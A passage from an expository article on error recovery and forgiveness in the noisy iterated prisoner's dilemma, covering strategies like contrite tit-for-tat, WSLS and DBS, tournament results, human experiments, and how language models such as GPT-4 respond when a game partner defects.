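CTFT relies on both agents assigning the same labels. Suppose both cooperate in round 1 but B's software records a defection by A.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays** | cooperate (B records defect) | cooperate | defect | cooperate | defect |
| **B plays** | cooperate | defect | cooperate | defect | cooperate |
| **A's standing, according to B** | bad | good | bad | good | bad |
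| **B's standing, according to A** | good | bad | good | bad | good |

B defects in round 2 because it believes A is at fault. A believes it did nothing wrong, so it labels B bad and retaliates in round 3. By then B has accepted A's cooperation in round 2 as reparation, so it treats the retaliation as a new offense. Each agent considers itself in good standing throughout, so neither shows contrition. Boerlijst and colleagues give the average payoff as (T + S)/2, or 2.5 points a round, the same as for two feuding TFT agents.

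The feud ends if either agent cooperates when it would otherwise retaliate, so a little generosity would protect CTFT from such errors. If each agent forgave one offense in ten, a misread move would lead to nine retaliations on average instead of an endless series. The agents could also compare delivery records before retaliating, if they have records that both trust.

WSLS recovers from the same error without any of this. B, which misread the move, defects in round 2, both agents defect in round 3, and both cooperate in round 4. But B's partner loses 5 points despite making no error, while B loses nothing. TF2T ignores a single misread move.

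### Partners that keep defecting

WSLS has a different weakness. Against a partner that always defects, a WSLS agent cooperates and receives 0, switches to defection, receives 1 and switches back. It repeats this for the whole game and averages 0.5 points a round, while the defector averages 3. Forgiver also cooperates with such a partner every second round. CTFT cooperates once and then defects until the partner cooperates.

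The defector's 3 points equal what it would earn from steady cooperation, so it neither gains nor loses by defecting against WSLS. For a single deliberate defection, Boerlijst and colleagues show that WSLS is stable only if T + wP is less than R + wR, where w is the chance of another round. With the standard payoffs, w would have to be above 1, which is impossible. At a 99% chance of another round, though, a partner that defects once and then follows WSLS gains only 0.02 points on average. If the temptation payoff T is 4.5 instead of 5, WSLS is stable whenever w is above 0.75.

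Boerlijst and colleagues also designed a stricter version, Prudent Pavlov, which resumes cooperation after two rounds of mutual defection instead of one. It recovers from both execution and perception errors. With the standard payoffs, it is stable when w is above 0.618, the same threshold as for the fixed two-round punishment described earlier. The extra round increases the losses from a mistake. After one accidental defection, the agent at fault loses 2 points and the injured agent loses 7.

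In *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise*, a student paper from Delft University of Technology, Timmermans (2021) argues that no partner can outscore contrite tit-for-tat (CTFT) in the long run, even with execution errors. In simulations with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, two CTFT agents cooperated about as well as two generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) agents that forgave a fifth of defections. More generous versions of GTFT did better with each other, but a constant defector could exploit them unless the payoff for cooperation was high enough.

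### Partners with different rules

Two rules that each correct errors may fail to do so when paired with each other. If a WSLS agent defects by mistake against a CTFT agent, it defects again in round 2 because its first defection earned a high payoff. The CTFT agent retaliates in rounds 2 and 3. The WSLS agent cooperates in round 3 but receives 0, so it switches back to defection in round 4, just as the CTFT agent resumes cooperation. This three-round cycle repeats, giving each agent an average of 2 points a round. Boerlijst and colleagues calculate a long-run payoff equivalent to 2.33 points a round when errors are rare, barely above the 2.25 for two TFT agents.

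With a TFT partner, a CTFT agent can repair only its own mistakes. If the CTFT agent defects by accident, it accepts the retaliation and cooperation resumes. If the TFT agent defects by accident, it answers the CTFT agent's retaliation with another defection, and the two keep retaliating in turn. Contrition therefore works best when the partner is contrite too. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) reports consistent results from tournaments and simulations, in which generosity was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise and contrition was even more effective against players that had.

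### Contrition without labels

An agent can't always work out standing from recent moves. Boerlijst and colleagues point out that in a long run of alternating defections, only the agent that started it is in bad standing, and an agent with limited memory may no longer remember who that was. An agent with a short memory can still recognize a single recent mistake.

Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, used a supercomputer to search all the non-random rules with three rounds of memory. They looked for rules that cooperate reliably with copies of themselves when errors are rare, that never let a partner outscore them in the long run, and that outscore unconditional cooperators. About 4.3 trillion rules qualified. A fifth of them recover from a mistake exactly as contrite tit-for-tat does, with one retaliation that the agent at fault accepts without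 retaliating in turn. No qualifying rule can recover faster, because a rule that did not retaliate would let its partner outscore it.

Under CAPRI, one of these rules, an agent cooperates after mutual cooperation, accepts punishment for its own mistake, punishes a partner's defection once, returns to cooperation if either side cooperates after mutual defection, and otherwise defects. The agent must remember three rounds to tell contrition from exploitation. Suppose its last two moves were "defect, cooperate" and its partner's were "cooperate, defect". The partner may have been punishing the agent's mistake, or it may have defected earlier, accepted punishment and then defected again, and the agent can tell which only by checking the round before those two.

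CAPRI remains vulnerable to perception errors. If B misreads one of A's cooperative moves, B retaliates in round 2, A in round 3 and B again in round 4. By round 5 the recent moves no longer match any pattern for which CAPRI prescribes cooperation, so both agents defect until one of them cooperates by accident. With execution errors on 1% of moves, they would wait about 50 rounds for that accident, earning 1 point a round instead of 3. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* (2020), which extends the rule to larger groups, likewise finds that players eventually return to full cooperation if perception errors are rare enough.

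## Inferring whether a defection was an accident

Contrite tit-for-tat (CTFT) and CAPRI respond to the last few moves. An agent with a longer record can instead estimate how likely it is that a defection was an accident, and use that estimate to decide whether to forgive. It can compute the estimate with Bayes' rule from its earlier opinion of its partner, how often moves misfire, and an assumption about how an uncooperative partner would behave. That assumption largely determines how quickly a partner can regain trust.

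### How the suspected alternative affects trust

Suppose an agent is 90% sure that its partner always means to cooperate, and 5% of moves misfire. The only alternative it considers is that the partner always means to defect. Then the partner defects. A cooperative partner would do so 5% of the time and a constant defector 95% of the time, so the agent's belief that its partner is cooperative falls to

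(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.32.

If the partner cooperates in the next round, the belief returns to 90%. A constant defector almost never cooperates, so one cooperative move raises the belief as much as the defection lowered it.

Suppose the agent suspects a partner that intends to defect 30% of the time. Counting misfires, that partner defects in 32% of rounds and cooperates in 68%. A single defection is weaker evidence that the agent faces this kind of partner, and a single cooperative move is weaker evidence that it doesn't.

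| What the agent has seen | Belief if the alternative is a constant defector | Belief if the alternative means to defect 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing yet** | 90% | 90% |
| **One defection** | 32% | 58% |
| **One defection, then one cooperation** | 90% | 66% |
| **One defection, then six cooperations** | almost 100% | 91% |
| **Two defections in a row** | 2% | 18% |

The agent that allows for occasional defection loses less trust at first but needs six cooperative rounds to regain it. If a designer lists only "cooperative" and "hostile" as possible partner types, the agent will therefore overreact to one defection and trust its partner again after one cooperative move.

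These figures also hold only if misfires are independent. If a network outage lasts two days, a data supplier will miss two deliveries in a row, and the second miss gives almost no new evidence about the supplier's intentions. An agent that treats the two misses as separate evidence will lose trust in the supplier much too fast.

### Why one half is the wrong threshold

Whether an agent should forgive depends on how likely its partner is to be cooperative and on what the agent stands to gain or lose, and here the stakes are very uneven. An agent that ignored the stakes and forgave only when its partner was more likely cooperative than not would retaliate at 32%.

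Suppose the alternative to a cooperative partner is again a constant defector, each round has a 99% chance of being followed by another, and the agent must either cooperate once more or defect for good. If the partner is a defector, the agent loses 1 point by cooperating and can then stop. If the partner is cooperative and no further errors occur, cooperation earns 300 points on average, against 104 for defecting for good. The agent risks 1 point to gain 196, so cooperating once more is worthwhile if the agent thinks the probability that its partner is cooperative is above 1/197, or about 0.5%.

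For a continuation probability w above one half, the threshold is (1 − w)/(3w − 1). It is 7.7% at w = 7/8 and rises to 50% when w falls to 0.6, where the relationship lasts two and a half rounds on average.

The agent should still give up eventually, because each further defection lowers its belief. In the example, the belief is 32% after one defection, 2.4% after two in a row and 0.13% after three. With a 99% chance of another round, the agent should try again after the second defection but not after the third. With a 7/8 chance, it should try again only after the first.

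The calculation compares a trial with ending cooperation altogether. The agent could instead retaliate once against a contrite partner that knows it is at fault and still keep the relationship, which weakens the case for immediate forgiveness. The calculation also leaves out deterrence, even though a partner that knows the threshold is low may defect on purpose.

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent whose threshold for cooperating depends on the stakes. Their Bayesian Reciprocator values a partner's payoff in proportion to its belief that the partner is the same kind of agent. It will give up c points so that its partner gains b points when that belief is above c/b. If it would give up 1 point and its partner would gain 3, a belief of just over one third is enough.

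Simulations in *Inferring to C or not to C* (Patra, Sengupta and colleagues, 2023) likewise suggest that the best response to a belief about a partner depends on the payoffs. The simulated agents inferred a partner's rule and then acted either more or less generously than that rule. The less generous agents outperformed a wider range of fixed rules, but the more generous agents did better when cooperation brought large benefits relative to its cost.

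### An agent that models hidden intentions

Mahadew and Shock built an agent that distinguishes intended moves from executed ones. It can't observe intentions, only moves that may differ from what was intended. It is given the error rate ε but has to learn how its partner's intentions respond to events, which it does by counting what seems to follow each combination of intentions. It chooses moves partly for their expected payoff and partly for what it could learn about the partner.

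Their analysis treats a lone defection as an accident if the probability that it was one is above one half. As the first section explained, this requires the prior belief p in a cooperative intention to be above 1 − ε. At 5% noise, p must be above 95%, so the 90% prior in the example wasn't enough.

An agent that considers several rounds together can tolerate more. Mahadew and Shock compare two explanations for what happens over h rounds. Either the partner meant to cooperate in every round, with prior probability pʰ, or it meant to defect in every round. The largest number of defections that the agent will attribute to noise is

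k* = ⌊ ½ ( h + ln[pʰ/(1 − pʰ)] / ln[(1 − ε)/ε] ) ⌋,

where the half brackets mean rounding down. The first term, h, would put the limit at half the rounds. The second raises or lowers it according to the agent's prior belief, which has less influence when noise is rare and each move is more informative. With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the agent forgives no defections if it considers one round alone, but up to two if it considers five. A constant defector would need three accidental cooperations in five rounds to pass as cooperative.

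A partner that defects only sometimes is much more likely to pass. One that intends to defect 30% of the time would stay within the limit of two defections in about 81% of five-round periods. Mahadew and Shock found that allowing for such mixed behavior lowers the limit by at most one defection in the cases they checked. Even with a limit of one, this partner would pass about half the time.

They tested the agent in games of 5,000 rounds with the standard payoffs, repeating each condition with 30 random seeds, and compared it with an agent that used similar learning methods but treated every executed move as intended. They report that the agent that infers intentions did consistently better against tit-for-tat (TFT). The advantage looks small in the shorter runs they used to choose settings. With the chosen settings, the two agents scored 2.78 and 2.77 points a round at 5% noise, and 2.57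 each at 10%. The inferring agent also had an advantage in this comparison because only it had the true error rate.

When Mahadew and Shock removed the value placed on information about the partner, neither agent reached mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat in more than 20% of rounds, while the full version reached it in 70% of rounds at 10% noise. An agent that has begun to distrust its partner has little immediate reason to cooperate, so it may never discover that the partner would have responded well.

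But better inference doesn't always produce more cooperation. Against win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), both agents learned to defect repeatedly, and the inferring agent only took longer to start. Repeated defection scores as well against WSLS as cooperation does.

### Why two inferring agents can lose trust in each other

The agent's most serious failure came when it played a copy of itself. The two copies both cooperated in 80% of rounds at 5% noise and 60% at 10%, but only 25% at 15%. Noise alone doesn't explain the drop, because two agents that always meant to cooperate would still both do so in 72% of rounds at 15% noise.

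The collapse begins when A defects by accident and B concludes that the defection was probably deliberate. B therefore intends to defect, and A correctly detects this and retaliates deliberately, which seems to confirm B's mistaken conclusion. Both agents also add these defections to their counts, so each becomes less confident that its partner will cooperate and quicker to treat the next accident as deliberate.

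After 500 rounds, the agents' learned estimate that a partner would keep cooperating after mutual cooperation was 0.954 at 5% noise, 0.907 at 10% and 0.761 at 15%. To read a lone defection as an accident, they needed estimates above 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 respectively. Their estimates were just high enough for forgiveness at the two lower noise levels and clearly too low at the highest. Over five rounds, k* was two at all three levels, so the agents had not become worse at telling an accident from sustained hostility. But at 15% noise, the estimated chance that a partner would intend to cooperate five rounds in a row had fallen to about 26%.

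TFT can't contribute to this spiral because it has no beliefs to revise. It responds to a defection the same way in round 4,000 as in round 4, so the other agent can learn its response. When both agents are learning, neither has a fixed rule for the other to learn. Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games*, make the same point about an agent that infers its partner's rule and copies it. The agent's belief can converge on the partner's actual rule if that rule is fixed, but not if the partner is also inferring and adjusting.

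Slower learning greatly increased cooperation in Mahadew and Shock's trial runs at 5% noise. Pairs that looked five rounds ahead cooperated in 82% of rounds when they updated their model every 50 rounds, but in only 16% when they updated it every five. Frequent updates let a short run of bad luck change an agent's behavior before it had better evidence.

The initial belief mattered even more at high noise. The table gives points per round for pairs that started with different expectations. For comparison, the last row gives the calculated long-run average for two generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) agents that forgive a fixed third of defections.

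| Pair | 5% noise | 10% noise | 15% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inferring, no initial expectation** | 2.84 | 2.69 | 2.11 |
| **Inferring, expecting reciprocity** | 2.91 | 2.87 | 2.81 |
| **Inferring, expecting defection** | 2.92 | 2.71 | 1.71 |
| **GTFT with q = 1/3** | 2.86 | 2.74 | 2.64 |

Inferring agents with no initial expectation did no better than GTFT at any of these noise levels, although their scores include the time they spent learning. Pairs that initially expected reciprocity did better than GTFT at every level, and at 15% noise they cooperated in 71% of rounds, close to the maximum the noise allowed. Mahadew and Shock tested these expectations only between matching agents, so the results don't show how much a deliberate defector could take from such a trusting agent.

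The Bayesian Reciprocator deals with the spiral more directly, by modeling what its partner believes about it. If it defects by accident and its partner retaliates, it can treat the retaliation as only weak evidence of selfishness, because a fair-minded partner would now have reason to distrust it. In simulations by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, fixed cooperative rules failed once the error rate exceeded 10%, while the Reciprocator still outcompeted all the other strategies at error rates of 20% to 30%. It also forgives less readily in early rounds than later, when it has more evidence about its partner.

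The Reciprocator's list of possible partners included every type in the simulation, an advantage that a deployed agent would lack. It also assumed that both sides had seen the same events. In a version where players met only once and judged each other by watching other encounters, cooperation could survive execution errors on more than 20% of moves. But perception errors of 7.5% were enough for selfish players to take over.

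### Learning a partner's habits

Au and Nau entered the Derived Belief Strategy (DBS) in the noisy 2005 tournament described earlier. The program looks for patterns in a partner's play and treats isolated departures from them as noise.

DBS groups rounds by the outcome of the round before. If the partner responds to an outcome the same way several times in a row, DBS adopts that response as a rule, for example that the partner cooperates after mutual cooperation. When the partner breaks a rule, DBS keeps the rule and starts counting violations. The count resets to zero if the partner follows the rule the next time it applies. DBS treats the partner as changed only when the count exceeds a threshold, which was four in the best version. It chooses its own moves by looking 60 rounds ahead and finding the best reply to the habits it has learned.

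This patience is useful because accidents often come close together. Au and Nau calculate that at 10% noise, a 200-round game has an 84% chance of misfires in two consecutive rounds and a 16% chance of three in a row. Tit-for-two-tats (TF2T) would retaliate after two consecutive accidental defections, just as it would if they were deliberate.

In the opening rounds, DBS has no learned habits to rely on, so it starts by assuming that its partner plays TFT. The best long-run reply to TFT is to cooperate whatever has just happened. DBS therefore doesn't retaliate against an early defection either, unless enough contradictions build up for it to abandon that assumption.

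The best version of DBS came third of 165 programs, averaging 408 points per game. The two programs above it each had 19 helper programs that deliberately fed them points. Au and Nau calculate that DBS would have won if such teams had been limited to ten programs. TF2T came 30th and TFT came 33rd, with about 388 points each. Among the programs outside these teams, DBS and TF2T reached mutual cooperation about equally often, in 54% and 55% of rounds. But DBS cooperated with a defecting partner in only 15% of rounds, and TF2T did so in 20%.

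Au and Nau also entered a program that learned its partner's behavior but had no special method for detecting noise. It finished around 30th in three of the tournament's five runs and around 70th in the other two. This suggests much of DBS's success came from waiting before it revised its model of its partner, though the programs also differed in other ways.

Later tests by other researchers support the result for noisy games. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, repeated a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times at 5% noise, and DBS won about three quarters of the repeats. DBS did not win at 1% noise with its usual settings. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran more than a thousand tournaments with noise of up to 10% and varying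 sets of opponents. DBS came first in at least half of those it entered. It fell out of the top 15 when matches could end after any round, possibly because shorter matches leave less time to learn a partner's habits.

### When a partner can hide behind noise

This kind of patience lets a partner get away with rare, deliberate defections. Au and Nau use the term "hypocrite" for a partner that plays TFT most of the time but occasionally defects without provocation. DBS can't distinguish these defections from accidents, and the count of violations resets each time the partner returns to its usual behavior.

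An agent that never resets its count will eventually detect deliberate defections, but this may take a long time. Suppose a partner deliberately defects in 5% of rounds and the agent knows to test for that rate. At 5% noise, the agent sees defections in 9.5% of rounds, compared with 5% for an honest partner. It needs about 130 rounds on average for its belief that the partner is honest to fall from 90% to 50%. It needs about 40 rounds at 1% noise and 270 at 10%. If the partner deliberately defects in 30% of rounds, six rounds are enough at 5% noise. A partner can therefore avoid detection if it deliberately defects no more often than accidents occur and the relationship ends before the difference shows.

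Each time the agent forgives a defection, the hypocrite gains 2 points and the agent loses 3. If this happens five times in 100 rounds, the hypocrite gains 10 points and the agent loses 15. The agent would lose far more by ending cooperation, because it would then get 1 point a round instead of about 2.85. Even an agent that has identified a hypocrite should therefore look for a way to stop it from benefiting from defections before giving up on cooperation.

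One way to make defection unprofitable is fixed generosity, where an agent retaliates against at least two thirds of defections without needing to know what caused them. An agent that infers causes could keep the same minimum rate of retaliation, however confident it is that a defection was an accident. It would then sometimes punish a partner it correctly believes to be innocent.

The agents could also tell each other when a move has misfired. But in *Maintaining Cooperation in Noisy Environments* (2006), Au and Nau doubt that any communication protocol could reliably identify accidents between agents that don't fully trust each other, because an agent that defects deliberately has an incentive to report it as an error.

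## Tournaments between programs and experiments with people

The calculations so far compare how rules perform against partners whose behavior is known. A deployed agent meets partners that other people designed, whose rules are rarely known. Researchers have studied this situation with tournaments between submitted programs and laboratory games between people.

### Why each tournament has a different winner

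Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Every program played every other program, and the one with the highest average score won. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit-for-tat (TFT), won the first tournament in a field of 14 and the second in a field of 63. Neither tournament included errors that changed a program's intended move.

In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving code of all 63 programs working again and repeated Axelrod's tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat (TFT) won 63% of the repeats and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31%, so Axelrod's single run could plausibly have had a different winner.

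When Knight and colleagues reversed 1% of moves, average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and several programs from the middle of the original ranking rose to the top. Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of TFT. It plays much like TFT but has extra routines for escaping mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Every 25 rounds it also checks whether its partner seems random or hostile, and if so it starts defecting. The comparison is a little unfair to the other programs, because their designers might have added similar routines if the rules had included noise.

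The table adds three other fields, including the noisy 2005 tournament described earlier.

| Field | Moves reversed | Winner | Place of TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Axelrod's 63 programs** | none | TFT | 1st |
| **The same 63 programs** | 1% | a program that cooperated less than average | below 10th |
| **The 63 plus a small set of later rules** | none | a generous variant of TFT | 4th |
| **The 63 plus 209 later rules** | none | a rule trained by computer | below 16th |
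| **165 programs entered in 2005** | 10% | a program with 19 helpers | 33rd |

In the third of these fields, generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) with q = 1/3 came third. The winner scored only 0.02 points a round more than tit-for-tat (TFT).

Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991), in *When in Doubt*, held a tournament to find rules that cope with noise. TFT did rather poorly, while rules that cooperated more than their partners did were quite effective. In the noisy rerun of Axelrod's tournament, by contrast, the winner cooperated less often than TFT (61% of rounds versus 70%). Both results are possible because a program's score is an average over its opponents, so generosity can do well against one set of opponents and badly against another.

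Suppose, for example, that games are long, errors are rare, and every partner either plays tit-for-tat (TFT) or alternates between defecting and cooperating. With the standard payoffs, TFT averages 2.25 points a round against TFT and 2.5 against an alternator. Tit-for-two-tats (TF2T) averages almost 3 against TFT, because it doesn't retaliate after a single defection and so an error doesn't set off a cycle of retaliation, but it averages only 1.5 against an alternator. TF2T therefore scores higher than TFT if fewer than three in seven partners are alternators, and lower if more are.

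Axelrod's second field suited TFT for a similar reason. Entrants knew that TFT had won the first tournament, and many wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. Knight and colleagues added every set of one to four later rules to the field, and TFT still won between 61% and 85% of the resulting tournaments. It did much worse when later rules made up most of the field.

Most of the top places in that largest field went to rules that Harper and colleagues had trained by computer against more than 170 opponents. The trained rules also did well in noisy tournaments, as did the Derived Belief Strategy (DBS). The trained rules succeeded partly because training can fit a rule closely to opponents known in advance. Some of Axelrod's original entrants also did well in this field when there was noise. The best of them came fifth of 272 with 1% of moves reversed and third with 5%.

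Whether the other players have adapted to noise also matters, so Wu and Axelrod recommend generosity with some groups of players and contrition with others, as described earlier. Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) was not robust in their tests, which fits its weakness against partners that always defect.

A developer choosing a rule for an AI agent would therefore need to know roughly which partners the agent will meet. The tournament programs were also fixed, whereas developers can change real agents after seeing which rules are easy to exploit.

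### How people treat a first defection

Fudenberg and colleagues studied 384 people at a Harvard laboratory in 2009 and 2010. Pairs played a donation game in which a player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8. After each round the game continued with probability 7/8, and nobody played a second game with the same partner. The computer reversed one intended move in eight. At the highest benefit, other groups played with one move in sixteen reversed, or none. Players learned when the computer had reversed their own move, but not when it had reversed their partner's.

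The experiment separates two kinds of forgiveness in the broad sense of returning to cooperation. Leniency means not punishing a first defection. Forgiveness, in the narrower sense that Fudenberg and colleagues use, means punishing and then cooperating again. TFT does this, but it is not lenient. A version of grim trigger (GRIM) that defects permanently only after three consecutive rounds with a defection is lenient but not forgiving.

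The researchers measured leniency by how often a player cooperated in the round after a partner's first defection, counting only pairs who had both cooperated in every earlier round. They measured forgiveness by how often players returned to cooperating after they had started by cooperating, met a defection and just defected themselves. The figures come from the last four games of each session, when players had some experience.

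| Benefit divided by cost | Moves reversed | Overall cooperation | Leniency | Forgiveness after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1.5** | 1 in 8 | 32% | below 30% | 15% |
| **2** | 1 in 8 | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| **2.5** | 1 in 8 | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| **4** | 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| **4** | 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| **4** | none | 78% | 42% | 19% |

Noise made people more lenient, and many wrote afterwards that they had assumed a first defection was an error. People were much less willing to resume cooperation once they had started punishing. An agent's first failure may therefore do it little harm with people, but it may have trouble recovering if a second one brings retaliation.

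This leniency was much greater than GTFT could safely show. In this game, GTFT's largest safe generosity is 1 − c/[bw(1 − 2ε)], where b is the benefit, c is the cost, w is 7/8 and ε is the error rate. The factor (1 − 2ε) accounts for errors, which weaken the connection between what a partner intends and how the agent treats it. With one move in eight reversed, the limit is 24% when the benefit is twice the cost, yet people let 63% of first defections pass. They could safely do so because many of them responded much more harshly to repeated defections.

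### Which strategies people used and what they earned

Players' strategies can't be observed directly, so Fudenberg and colleagues estimated how common each of 20 candidates was. They took some from the theoretical literature and added others after reading players' descriptions of what they had done. Their statistical model assumes that each player keeps to one strategy but sometimes chooses a move that departs from it. They used maximum likelihood to find the mix of strategies that makes the recorded choices most probable. In the games where one move in eight was reversed, the fitted model implies that players departed from their strategy in about 9% to 12% of choices. The method recovered the right mix from simulated games, although it could miss strategies that fewer than 5% of players used.

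The next table gives the estimated shares for the lowest and highest benefits, with one move in eight reversed. It also shows how many points each strategy would earn per game against that mix of players.

| Strategy | Share, benefit 1.5 times cost | Points | Share, benefit 4 times cost | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | 29% | 3.7 | 23% | 21.0 |
| **GRIM** | 14% | 3.0 | 4% | 24.0 |
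| **TFT** | 19% | 2.4 | 7% | 29.0 |
| **TF2T** | 5% | 1.5 | 20% | 29.7 |
| **Punish twice after two defections in a row** | 0% | 1.9 | 12% | 29.6 |
| **GRIM that waits for three rounds with a defection** | 6% | 1.8 | 11% | 29.2 |
| **WSLS** | 0% | 0.7 | 0% | 25.4 |
| **Defect once, then play TF2T** | 0% | 1.9 | 0% | 29.7 |

When cooperation brought little benefit, constant defection was both the most common strategy and the most profitable. At the three higher benefit-to-cost ratios, the strategy in use that earned the most was always lenient. Even so, nearly a quarter of players always defected when the benefit was four times the cost, and they earned about 30% less than they would have with tit-for-two-tats (TF2T). Fudenberg and colleagues think these players rarely tried cooperating and so never learned that it earned more.

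The players' forgiveness also differed from that of GTFT, which forgives at random. When the researchers added random strategies to the estimation, most of the leniency still came from people who remembered more than one round. Kindness did not seem to explain the leniency either. After the main games, players could give money to a stranger, and those who gave more were not more lenient.

TF2T did well partly because nobody exploited it. Defecting in the first round and then playing TF2T would have earned slightly more than any cooperative strategy when the benefit was highest, and about 1% more when the benefit was twice the cost. The estimates showed no sign that people used this strategy at those benefit levels. A program that searches for the best reply might well find it, so the success of lenient people is weak evidence that lenient AI agents would be safe from exploitation.

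However, errors can make some lenient rules harder to exploit. For example, one version of GRIM defects forever after two consecutive rounds with a defection. Without errors, a partner can defect once without punishment and then cooperate. With errors, an accidental defection in the next round would trigger permanent defection. Fudenberg and colleagues calculate that when the benefit is four times the cost, this risk deters deliberate defection if errors affect between about 3% and 28% of moves.

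The games lasted about eight rounds on average, and players earned about $22 a session, including $10 for taking part. They show how people behave when a wrong guess about a partner costs a few cents. A company whose agent has just missed a large payment might be less patient.

### What a generous partner communicates

Van Lange and colleagues tested a different kind of generosity, in which a partner always gives slightly more than it last received. In each round, players could give away up to ten coins, each worth twice as much to the recipient as to the giver. Participants believed they were playing another person, but the partner was a program that gave back either as many coins as it had last received (TFT) or one more (TFT+1). In the noisy games, the computer removed two coins from a gift in 8 of the 53 rounds. The analysis covered 184 people.

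If a participant also copies exactly, the participant and a TFT partner copy each other's two-coin shortfall for the rest of the game. With a TFT+1 partner, the shortfall is gone after two replies, because the partner restores one coin with each reply.

| Partner | Coins given without noise | Coins given with noise |
|---|---|---|
| **TFT** | 7.6 | 5.1 |
| **TFT+1** | 6.8 | 6.6 |

Noise lowered participants' gifts to the TFT partner by about 1.1 standard deviations but hardly changed their gifts to the generous partner. Under noise, people gave the generous partner about 0.6 standard deviations more than they gave TFT, and their impression of it was about 1.5 standard deviations better. Van Lange and colleagues argue that giving an extra coin shows good intentions, so the next shortfall looks less selfish.

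However, the generous partner itself earned only slightly more than TFT, with 7.97 guilders a round compared with 7.86, averaged over the games with and without noise. Most of the extra value went to the participants. In an earlier experiment by the same team, where errors added coins as often as they removed them, generosity under noise raised joint earnings but did not make participants give more.

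In *Promoting Cooperation and Trust in “Noisy” Situations*, Klapwijk and Van Lange used a parcel-delivery game to examine trust more closely. Each player drove a parcel through a virtual city for the other, and a slow delivery raised the driver's payoff but lowered the sender's. The partner was again a program. In the second of two experiments, with 122 people, it matched the participant's last delivery time or was four seconds faster or slower. In the noisy version, roadblocks delayed the partner by seven seconds in three of nine rounds.

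Participants rated their trust in the partner from 1 to 7. Roadblocks lowered trust in the matching partner from 4.2 to 3.2, about 1.1 standard deviations, but trust in the generous partner stayed at 4.2 or above. The effect on behavior was weaker. With roadblocks, participants delivered only 1.4 seconds faster on average for the generous partner than for the matching one, about 0.3 standard deviations. When Klapwijk and Van Lange averaged over the whole game, roadblocks did not reduce cooperation significantly more with one type of partner than with another. Over time, however, participants sped up for the generous partner but not for the matching one.

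Klapwijk and Van Lange conclude that generosity communicates trust, which encourages the other person to give the benefit of the doubt after a delay. Both studies measured people's opinions only after the game, so successful cooperation may have caused the good opinions rather than the reverse. Participants also saw the generous parcel partner as weaker than the matching one, and a competitive partner might exploit that apparent weakness. Van Lange and colleagues warn that generosity is risky among people who mainly want to outdo each other. They also cite simulations in which giving slightly less than one received worked better when errors affected at least half of all moves.

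In the first parcel experiment, 204 people cooperated about as much with a partner that delivered quickly whatever they did as with tit-for-tat (TFT). They had little reason to exploit the first partner, because they played eight rounds for hypothetical money that only improved their chance of winning a €15 gift certificate. An AI agent that pays real money for each delivery gives its partners a much stronger reason to deliver slowly.

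## How language models respond when a partner defects

In a well-known early experiment, Akata, Schulz and colleagues paired OpenAI's GPT-4 with a program that defected in the first of ten rounds and cooperated in the other nine (*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, 2023). GPT-4 never cooperated with it again, whereas people often let a first defection pass, especially when they know that mistakes can happen. Later experiments have found everything from permanent retaliation to models that forgive most defections. The results vary because both the experiments and the models differ.

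### GPT-4 and other early models

Akata and colleagues (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) labeled the two options F and J so that the names wouldn't suggest an answer. GPT-4 kept defecting when they reordered or renamed the options, or counted payoffs in dollars or coins instead of points.

However, refusing to forgive earned more points in this experiment. After its opening defection, the program cooperated whatever GPT-4 did, so defecting earned GPT-4 10 points a round, while cooperating earned 8. GPT-4 also knew when the game would end. When the researchers told it in advance that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds.

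The experiment also can't show which rule GPT-4 followed. Grim trigger (GRIM) and win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) would both keep defecting against this partner, WSLS because each defection earns a high payoff. Tit-for-tat (TFT) would retaliate in round 2 and cooperate from round 3. GPT-4 also went back to cooperating in round 3 when the researchers told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

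In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 in 100-round games against partners that cooperated with a fixed probability each round. They looked for three traits that tit-for-tat combines: it doesn't defect first, it retaliates against unprovoked defection, and it forgives a partner that returns to cooperation. No model showed all three against any one partner. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were forgiving when the partner defected in fewer than 30% of rounds, but they retaliated little. Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds unless its partner always cooperated.

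A partner that cooperates 90% of the time looks much like a well-meaning one that defects by mistake 10% of the time, so Llama 3's harshness would be damaging in a relationship where such mistakes happen. But these random partners didn't respond to anything the models did, so forgiving them could never win back their cooperation. Constant defection was the best reply to all of them.

### Five models and the rules they played

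In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) asked models what they would do after each possible outcome of the previous round. Their prompts described the game with the standard payoffs and neutral options called L and R. The table shows how often each model chose to cooperate in 50 trials.

| Model | Opening move | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the model defected | Both defected | Closest rule |
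|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | WSLS |
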